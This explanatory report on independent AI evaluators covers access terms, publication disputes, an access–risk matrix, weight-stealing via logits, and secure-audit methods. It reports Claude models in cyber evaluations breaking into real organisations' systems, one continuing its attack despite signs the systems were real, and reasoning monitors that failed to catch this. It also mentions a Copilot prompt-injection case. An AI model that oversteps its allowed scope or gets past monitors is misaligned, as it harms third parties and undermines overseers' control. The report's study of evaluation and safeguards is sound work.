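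Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work itself, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose that business as well as the evaluation contract if it offends Anthropic.

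A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The group also asked for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues had made similar proposals in January. They wanted auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between AI companies and auditing firms to wait before starting work.

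### The dispute over publication

The September promises left open who would decide what the public could read. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking on 5 October for strict editorial control. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

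The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would hamper the evaluators, because few organisations do this work and comparisons between companies are among the most useful things they can offer.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the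 company's consent. What evaluators can publish under such a clause depends on what the company calls confidential, and the facts that reveal a risk may also be trade secrets.

### The terms agreed in October and November

Anthropic announced its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge publicly. The third tier, which METR has, adds access close to an employee's.

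OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations that it calls embedded assessors. The table compares their terms with those of two of Anthropic's evaluators.

| Company and evaluator | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six staff with office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; narrow redactions |
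| Anthropic: SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own safety controls | Only employees whom OpenAI has authorised; redaction of confidential evidence |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run at first; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
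| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models used only inside the company |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Study of model internals during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is the closest to what the companies promised in September, but it excludes customer data, among other things. METR therefore cannot draw test questions from real conversations, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.5. It would have to rely on Anthropic's account of how people use and misuse the models.

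OpenAI's arrangements fall further short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

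The rules on conversations with staff are especially restrictive for Apollo Research. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition protects the public from gossip, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But an employee has no private way to report a problem through the assessors.

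According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. He does not claim to know whether the firings were justified, but he expects them to discourage other employees from talking to outsiders. He also objects that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, because he considers checking this an evaluator's main job.

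Some of OpenAI's terms favour the assessors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, feasibility or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential to the deal. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

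The committee, but not the public, will therefore see Transluce's results on internal models. That removes much of the public benefit of embedding Transluce's staff, since outsiders can already run some tests on released models. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled its terms.

### Evidence that only the evaluator sees

When an evaluator publishes a conclusion without the evidence, readers have to trust its judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such trust is not enough given the current state of the science. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but AI companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could verify this way, and researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants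 the evidence to be public so that other researchers can argue over it and develop standards.

METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates her point. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to weigh it. Other experts, who might have interpreted this evidence differently, cannot see it. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, METR could state that the redactions removed nothing important beyond what it noted in the text.

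In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it. METR's new terms allow Anthropic only narrowly defined redactions. Even under the older terms, METR could publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

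## How auditor access can expose models and data

METR has six people working with Anthropic's hardware under its terms with the company. Anthropic has to trust all six not to leak its secrets or let anyone else use their accounts. An auditor who received a copy of a model's weights would also need somewhere safe to keep them.

The RUSI taskforce drew up a detailed list of risks through workshops and interviews with 39 experts from AI companies, testing firms, government and civil society. Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories and treat weaponisation (using a model to do real harm) as a possible result of the others.

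| Risk | Who might exploit it | Example | Who had the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: copying the weights, or training a new model on the old one's answers | States, competitors | OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on its models' answers | Users of OpenAI's ordinary interface |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model | States, criminals, competitors, insiders | In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google employee of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about its AI data centres | An employee |
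| Model manipulation: altering a model so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend | States, criminals, competitors, insiders | The maker of WormGPT, a tool for criminals, claimed to have fine-tuned an openly published model on malicious data | Anyone |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | States, criminals | Hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot reveal private data | Anyone who could send an email |
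| Credential compromise: stealing login details | States, criminals | Attackers stole access tokens from a customer-service chatbot and used them to take companies' data | A software supplier |
| Accidental exposure | No attacker needed | Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing network | Approved outside researchers |
| Access persistence: access that continues after it should have ended | States, criminals, compromised evaluators | A contractor left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone | A contractor |

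OpenAI's claim about DeepSeek is only an accusation, and the Copilot case is a flaw that researchers discovered. The open folder is a poor example of access persistence, because nobody kept access past a deadline. The LLaMA case is the only one in which a developer gave outsiders a model to study. The examples show that these attacks and mistakes can happen, but provide little evidence that attackers have used auditors. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They also note that companies disclose few incidents, so the shortage of known cases doesn't show that auditors are safe.

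### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
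| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
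| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, "medium" means the access helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. For example, reading a model's internals and seeing its test results both get "high" for accidental exposure. A leaked test report could help an attacker, but leaked weights are worse because they let anyone run the model indefinitely.

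The ratings rest on expert judgement as well as research and reported incidents. IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, which has a similar matrix, also relied on working groups, interviews and a survey. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes telling existing threats from potential ones as a major challenge.

The matrix's row for reading internals is too broad to settle many real requests, because it covers both an auditor who downloads the weights and one who sees activations from a few layers. Only the first could steal the model. Hurel and colleagues list login tokens as part of access to tools, and elsewhere name credential compromise as one of its risks, but the matrix doesn't rate that risk.

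### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved. According to Hurel and colleagues, the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That June, two US senators wrote to Meta to complain that it had released the model without restricting access.

The largest version of LLaMA has 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Meta could have stopped approving researchers after the leak, but it could not recall the copies.

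Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure. That describes Meta's part, though whoever posted the files probably did so on purpose. The leak is strong evidence against giving many people downloadable weights and relying on them to keep the files private, but we can infer little from it about audits in which the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### What logits reveal about a model

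Outsiders can sometimes learn part of a model's design, and even some of its weights, without receiving any files. A language model calculates its logits *z* in a final step:

*z* = *W h*

Here *h* is the hidden vector, a list of activations that changes with every input. *W* is a fixed matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The length of *h* is the model's width, which usually gives a rough idea of its total size.

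Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, and its matrix produces these logits:

*z*₁ = *h*₁, *z*₂ = *h*₂, *z*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Whatever the prompt, the third logit is the sum of the other two. Each output has three numbers, but the outputs all lie on a two-dimensional plane, so anyone who notices the pattern knows the model's width. Similarly, the largest LLaMA model produces 32,000 logits at a time, but its outputs all lie in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

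In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied this principle to five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths they found were correct, and asked them not to publish those of two versions of GPT-3.5. For two older models, the researchers also recovered the whole matrix *W*, apart from an unknown linear transformation, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

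The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer and no immediate practical use for what they had recovered. In the largest LLaMA model, *W* has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 0.4% of the total. A competitor might want to know a model's width but could not run the model with that information.

Grey-box access can reveal information that developers want to withhold. Under Anthropic's terms, for instance, METR doesn't get the model's architecture, but an auditor with complete log-probabilities could work out part of it. A developer could add noise to the log-probabilities, but this would make an auditor's estimates less precise, and Carlini and colleagues warn that it may also make the model less useful.

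Even without log-probabilities, someone who can query a model could train a new model on its answers, which is what OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had done. An auditor who sends 10,000 questions to a public product adds very little to that risk, because ordinary customers can send far more. The risk is greater with an unreleased model, because competitors have no other way to collect its answers.

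### Evaluators with weaker security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which should disrupt criminal groups and insiders but not states. A testing firm with a few dozen employees would struggle to reach even that level.

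Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year, and a 10% chance of stealing a copy from a testing firm. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 12%

With three such firms, the figure is about 29%. Even if the developer made its own systems perfectly secure, the figure would only fall to 27%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the developer's own security can't protect a copy that someone else holds.

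If the weights stay with the developer, a thief who breaks into the testing firm gets only the firm's ability to use the model, though that can still be serious. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began its limited release. A successful evaluator is also an attractive target because it may hold confidential material from several competing developers.

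### Personal data and trade secrets in fairness audits

The matrix covers advanced closed models and has no separate category for harm to the people described in the data. That harm is often the main risk in a fairness audit. The auditor may need each person's race, disability, health or criminal record, together with the decision they received. If the company has never recorded race, collecting it for the audit creates a new sensitive file.

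Removing names doesn't make such a file anonymous. Imagine a town of 20,000 people whose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so the chance that a given resident shares theirs with nobody else is

(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 71%

Someone who knew a neighbour's date of birth could probably find the neighbour's record and read the rest of it. An auditor who publishes only totals can still expose people. If a report says that an employer had two blind applicants and rejected both, people who know those applicants learn that they were rejected.

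Auditors may also be able to extract personal data from a model. Hurel and colleagues cite research that partially reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early language model. A company that has trained a model on customers' records may therefore expose those customers' data even if it withholds the records and only lets auditors query the model.

Trade secrets are easier to extract from simple models. If a credit score is a weighted sum of five answers plus a constant, six well-chosen queries are enough to calculate the five weights and the constant. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier researchers had recovered complete copies of small neural networks, but with methods that don't work on commercial language models. A lender with a simple formula may therefore lose more of its secret through black-box access than the developer of a large language model would.

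People who know a formula can also game it. The danger is much greater if the formula gives credit for something easy to fake, such as a keyword in a résumé, than if it depends mostly on age. But applicants can game the formula only if they learn it, so this danger is a stronger reason to limit what the auditor publishes than to limit what the auditor sees.

### Unrestricted models and hazardous results

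A dangerous-capability evaluation may involve no personal data, but the auditor often gets a more dangerous version of the model than customers do. Someone who steals the auditor's password may get a model that helps with anything, without the refusals and filters that customers face. Hurel and colleagues' matrix has a single row for queries, whichever version of the model answers them, so it doesn't capture this difference.

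The results can be hazardous too. An attacker learns little from an overall score, but a transcript could contain working instructions for an attack or a prompt that gets past the filters. The auditor's fine-tuning examples are also sensitive, because a few good ones can bring out a hidden skill, and someone might use them on an openly published model. The matrix's "low" rating for weaponisation of evaluation data is hard to justify for such material.

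If a developer notices quickly, it can limit the harm by canceling a stolen password or blocking a leaked prompt, but people whose medical records leak have no equivalent remedy.

### The cyber evaluations that reached real systems

The matrix leaves out a model's own misbehaviour, which caused some of the most serious known harm from outside testing. Hurel and colleagues considered only harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident.

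After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests. On 23 July it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, describes the findings from 141,006 test runs.

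Three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while taking tests built by Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluation firm. The tests required the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
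- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed the attacks, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic had not noticed them either, partly because it had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after each test. The incidents involved six runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six.

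The July search also missed some transcripts. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so correcting the prompt might not have been enough to prevent the attack.

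The unauthorised actions in AISI's own tests arose differently because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and found no evidence that they caused harm.

Tests like these require only queries, tools and a model with reduced cyber safeguards, so keeping the weights secure would not have protected the organisations that Claude attacked.

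### The terms for resuming the tests

Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations of unreleased models by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- The test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
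- Before the test, the evaluator has the model try to escape from the environment under close human supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no connection.
- A monitor follows the model's thinking, actions and network activity during the test. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

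Anthropic says it follows the same practices. If an outside test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong. This gives the company some influence over how outsiders test its models, and evaluators may have to accept less realistic tests. But the monitoring rule also means evaluators need to see the model's thinking, so in this case better security requires more access.

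Monitoring a model's reasoning has limits. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions during the run reliably caught this type of behaviour.

### Whether security is a pretext for secrecy

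A company that wants to hide embarrassing results can claim to be protecting its models, and there are grounds for suspecting that this happens. Few documented leaks involve evaluators, and none of the tests that Casper and colleagues listed requires a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some large AI companies embrace transparency while others allow almost no outside access to unreleased models. Differences in security might explain part of this variation, but we would expect companies with similar secrets and enemies to have more similar policies.

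RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that a single "securitisation narrative" now covers access for governments, evaluators and cybersecurity researchers, although they want it for different purposes. A good reason to keep an unrestricted model from thousands of security researchers may not justify keeping it from one evaluator.

Google supported the RUSI taskforce and would benefit from rules that limit access, which is a reason to read the taskforce's risk ratings carefully. But Hurel and colleagues explicitly reject a blanket restriction and argue that evaluators need meaningful access.

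Anthropic's response to the incidents is evidence that its concern was genuine. It briefly paused both its own and outsiders' cyber tests, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also paused higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic would have had no reason to delay its own work if it only wanted to keep evaluators out, though it was also under public pressure by then. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access for an eight-week investigation of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information.

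Some independent evidence about redactions comes from METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risks. METR found that the company's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. That finding covers one report from one company, and METR's later experience with the October 2026 assessment was less favourable.

A developer may refuse an auditor's request for the sake of either security or secrecy, so it helps to ask what a thief would gain from the requested item. Fear of theft is a strong reason not to send an auditor the weights, but a weak reason to withhold a list of subjects excluded from the training data, which would be of little use to a competitor. A company that sells complete log-probabilities to its customers can't refuse them to an auditor on the grounds that they reveal the model's width.

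## Ways to test a model without handing over its weights

An auditor can sometimes study a model's weights without having a copy of them. The developer can keep the model and run the auditor's tests on it, or both sides can use a machine that neither can look inside. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft, but each restricts the auditor's work.

| Arrangement | What the auditor submits | Where it runs | What comes back |
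|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Prompts, and instructions to read or change internal values | The developer's servers | Activations, gradients, or a fine-tuned model to query |
| Code written for a mock model | A finished program | The developer's servers, after a review | Results that the developer agrees to release |
| Secured room | Nothing, because the auditor goes to the model | Company computers | Notes and results that the company has checked |
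| Secure enclave | Encrypted test questions and code | An isolated part of a processor | Usually a score, with a signed record of what ran |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A question with a numerical answer, and often test data | The developer's computers | The answer, and a proof that it is correct |

### Research interfaces

Bucknall and Trager (2023) were early advocates of structured access for outside researchers. Charnock and colleagues define this as access through a controlled interface that permits deeper testing while protecting against misuse. An auditor might have the developer's server run 1,000 prompts and return the activations at one layer. A fuller interface would also let the auditor supply steering directions, request gradients, or fine-tune the model on their own data and query the result.

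Researchers already study the internals of openly published models that someone else hosts. They use NNsight, a programming library, to write instructions that read or change a model's activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, runs these programs on large models that many university teams couldn't afford to run. The method works technically, but companies may not offer it for closed models, whose weights they want to protect.

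An interface that returns too much can leak those weights. Many steps inside a language model multiply a list of activations *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

*y* = *W x*

If *W* has two columns, an auditor who sees the outputs for *x* = (1, 0) and *x* = (0, 1) knows the whole matrix. Any other set of linearly independent inputs also works, as long as it has as many inputs as *W* has columns. Most of the matrices in the largest LLaMA model have 8,192 columns, and every token in a document supplies another *x*. In principle, a few long documents would be enough to calculate one matrix, and the auditor could repeat the process for the others.

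A developer can prevent its model's weights from being copied by limiting how much data leaves its servers. At 100 megabytes a day, copying LLaMA's 130 gigabytes would take about three and a half years. An auditor building a probe from 10,000 prompts, with 8,192 activations for each, needs 164 megabytes, which would take two days to download.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals for secure testing protect the developer's model but not the auditor's test set. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can read all the test questions and train its next model on them. It could also connect the auditor to a different model from the one its customers use.

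### Code written for a mock model

A mock model accepts the same inputs as the real one and returns outputs in the same format, but has no valuable weights. The auditor writes and debugs a program on the mock, then sends it to the developer, who reads it and runs it on the real model. Confidential records can be handled the same way, with the developer giving the auditor a mock file of records about invented people.

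Running the auditor's code inside the company suits a fairness audit well, because nobody outside it has to see an application. The auditor writes a program that counts applicants and selections by sex and tests it on invented applicants. The company then runs the program on the real applications and returns four numbers, such as 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women selected.

Writing code against a mock model works badly for investigating the real model's internals, because the mock contains none of the patterns the auditor is looking for. In the hidden-objective audit, the verbaliser worked at one layer and failed at a later one. An auditor with a mock could not have discovered this without running code on the real model, reading the results and trying again. If each review takes one business day, an auditor with 20 business days gets at most 20 attempts. The developer's staff must also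 understand the code they review, since a program that appears to return an average could hide part of a weight matrix in the decimal places.

### Work in a secured room

Casper and colleagues suggest secure research environments, where auditors work with the model in person on company computers and take away only what the company has checked. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use routinely, including document review rooms, escorts and background checks. They also suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of which files the auditor opened.

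This is the best of the five arrangements for an open-ended search. In one afternoon, an auditor can notice an odd activation, look for its source in the training data and ask an engineer about it. METR's arrangement at Anthropic, with office space and company hardware, is a looser version. But the developer has to staff the room, which limits how many auditors it can host. It also can't erase what an auditor remembers, and its checks on outgoing notes can lead to disputes over redaction.

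Nuclear inspection is a useful precedent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit sites in countries that may distrust them, and the host can sometimes cover sensitive equipment while they work. Between visits, seals and cameras help reveal whether anyone has moved nuclear material. Inspectors can therefore check one fact about a secret site without learning everything else about it. They can also weigh uranium and compare the result with the declared amount, but AI auditors have no instrument that measures how dangerous a model is. A company can also copy a model in minutes and keep a version that the auditors never see.

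Financial auditors routinely work with confidential ledgers in their clients' offices. They also write to a client's bank to confirm its balance, much as a fairness auditor might ask applicants what decision they received. But the comparison is limited because, as Cotra argued, AI auditors have no equivalent of settled accounting rules.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe an audit that uses one in four steps:

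1. The enclave starts from software that both sides have agreed on. The chip signs a statement containing a fingerprint of that software and a new encryption key.
2. The auditor and the developer each check the signature and the fingerprint.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed record of which model and test produced it.

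Unlike a research interface, an audit run in an enclave can hide the test questions from the developer. If the company also runs its live model in an enclave, each customer would receive a signed record linking the answer to the audited model. This can protect against a company that shows the auditor one model and uses another.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, stored at reduced precision to save memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The table compares the enclave with the same number of ordinary processor cores and with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip developers normally use. The GPU ran the model at higher precision.

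| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. At these speeds, a test that uses a million tokens would take six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

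Most of the delay came from doing without a GPU, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they warned in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, which the largest models need. The reduced precision is also a problem, because the enclave can certify that the smaller version came from the original model but not that the two behave alike. The accuracy scores suggest that they behave slightly differently.

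In 2024, AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that Anthropic supplied a model, while AISI supplied biology questions and the code that put them to the model. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

The partners in this test used GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, also describes a small-scale test of a method not yet proven practical. We therefore can't infer much from the two-hour run time about how long a large modern model would take.

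OpenMined has since announced a double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model close to the state of the art. In a double-blind evaluation, neither side sees the other's secrets. OpenMined refers readers to accounts by Google DeepMind and the auditing institute AVERI. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on the same software, PySyft, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

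*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the procedure for GPU enclaves. Either side can rent the enclave, and the renter can switch it off but has no other special power. A developer that rents it could therefore stop an audit, though the auditor would notice. Each side can also give the other a mock version of its model or test to help write the code.

An enclave proves which code ran, but that code could still be harmful. The auditor's code could copy weights into the results, and the developer's code could save the test questions. Limiting the size of the results protects the weights very well, because one kilobyte can hold less than a hundred-millionth of a 130-gigabyte model. It protects the questions less well, because several of them can fit in a kilobyte.

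Keeping the results short also prevents the auditor from reading transcripts, which often show why a model failed. A single score is enough for a standard test but not for investigating sandbagging. An auditor could place a probe or a fine-tuning program in the enclave, but would have to decide in advance what it should do.

Both sides must also trust the company that made the hardware. Researchers have found ways to attack enclaves, for instance by measuring side effects of the computation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so people can choose which result to believe. But this gives a thief more targets, and breaking into one enclave would be enough to expose the model.

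Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for outside evaluations in the European Union that go deeper than queries. Charnock and colleagues, who include Tlaie, suggest that their highest access level could be suitable where privacy-preserving tools can support white-box methods. They caution that these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

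### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about a model is true without revealing the model. The company first commits to the model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, which would be different if the weights changed. The company then calculates the answer to the auditor's question and proves that the calculation used the committed weights.

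Checking a calculation can be much faster than repeating it. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two tables of numbers *A* and *B*, each 1,000 by 1,000, gives *C*. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion steps. The auditor can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers *r* and check whether

*A*(*B r*) = *C r*

which takes about three million. If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for AI models combine random checks like this with commitments, so that the auditor never sees the secret tables.

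*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZkAudit. The company commits to its training data, proves that it trained the model on them, and then answers questions about the data or the model. For example, a social network could prove that its recommendation system had not pushed a particular post down the rankings. On a small film recommender, estimating an item's rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. These costs exclude the proof of training.

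A ZkAudit check for demographic disparity cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran it on photographs of flowers, so the figure measures the cost of the computation, not the fairness of a real system. They also compare their most expensive audit, at $8,456, with the $13 million that a large US company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison favors their method, because a financial audit covers a whole company and theirs covered one small model.

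FairProof, the system that Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, describe, gives each person a certificate about their own decision. It finds a distance ε such that

if ‖*x* − *x*\*‖ ≤ ε, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*)

Here *x*\* is the person, *x* is anyone else, and the distance ignores protected traits such as gender. A bank could use this to prove to a rejected woman that it would also have rejected a man with the same finances. The certificate would not show whether the bank rejects more women than men overall, or whether it penalises career breaks.

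Later systems handle larger models or more people. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a limit on unfairness from the weights and summary information about the applicants, without running the model on each of them. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proves the gap between two groups' approval rates on real US mortgage applications. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs to language models.

| Source | Size of model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
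|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Two hidden layers of two to eight units | One decision about one person | About 1.17 minutes on a credit dataset |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | About 3.5 million weights | One training step on one image | Up to 328 seconds |
| *FairZK* | 47 million weights | A limit on the model's unfairness | 343 seconds |
| *ZK-SR117* | Not comparable | Approval gap over 32,768 applications | 32 proofs, each under 4 seconds |
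| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | One score on 512 tokens | About 131 seconds |

The last figure is an estimate. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on artificial numbers, and added up the times. They had not run a complete proof for a model of that size. Checking the proof takes the auditor less than half a second.

### A fixed statistic and an open-ended search

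Proofs work best when the auditor knows exactly what to calculate. When measuring a demographic parity gap, for example, the auditor can specify the calculation before the audit begins and needs only one number at the end.

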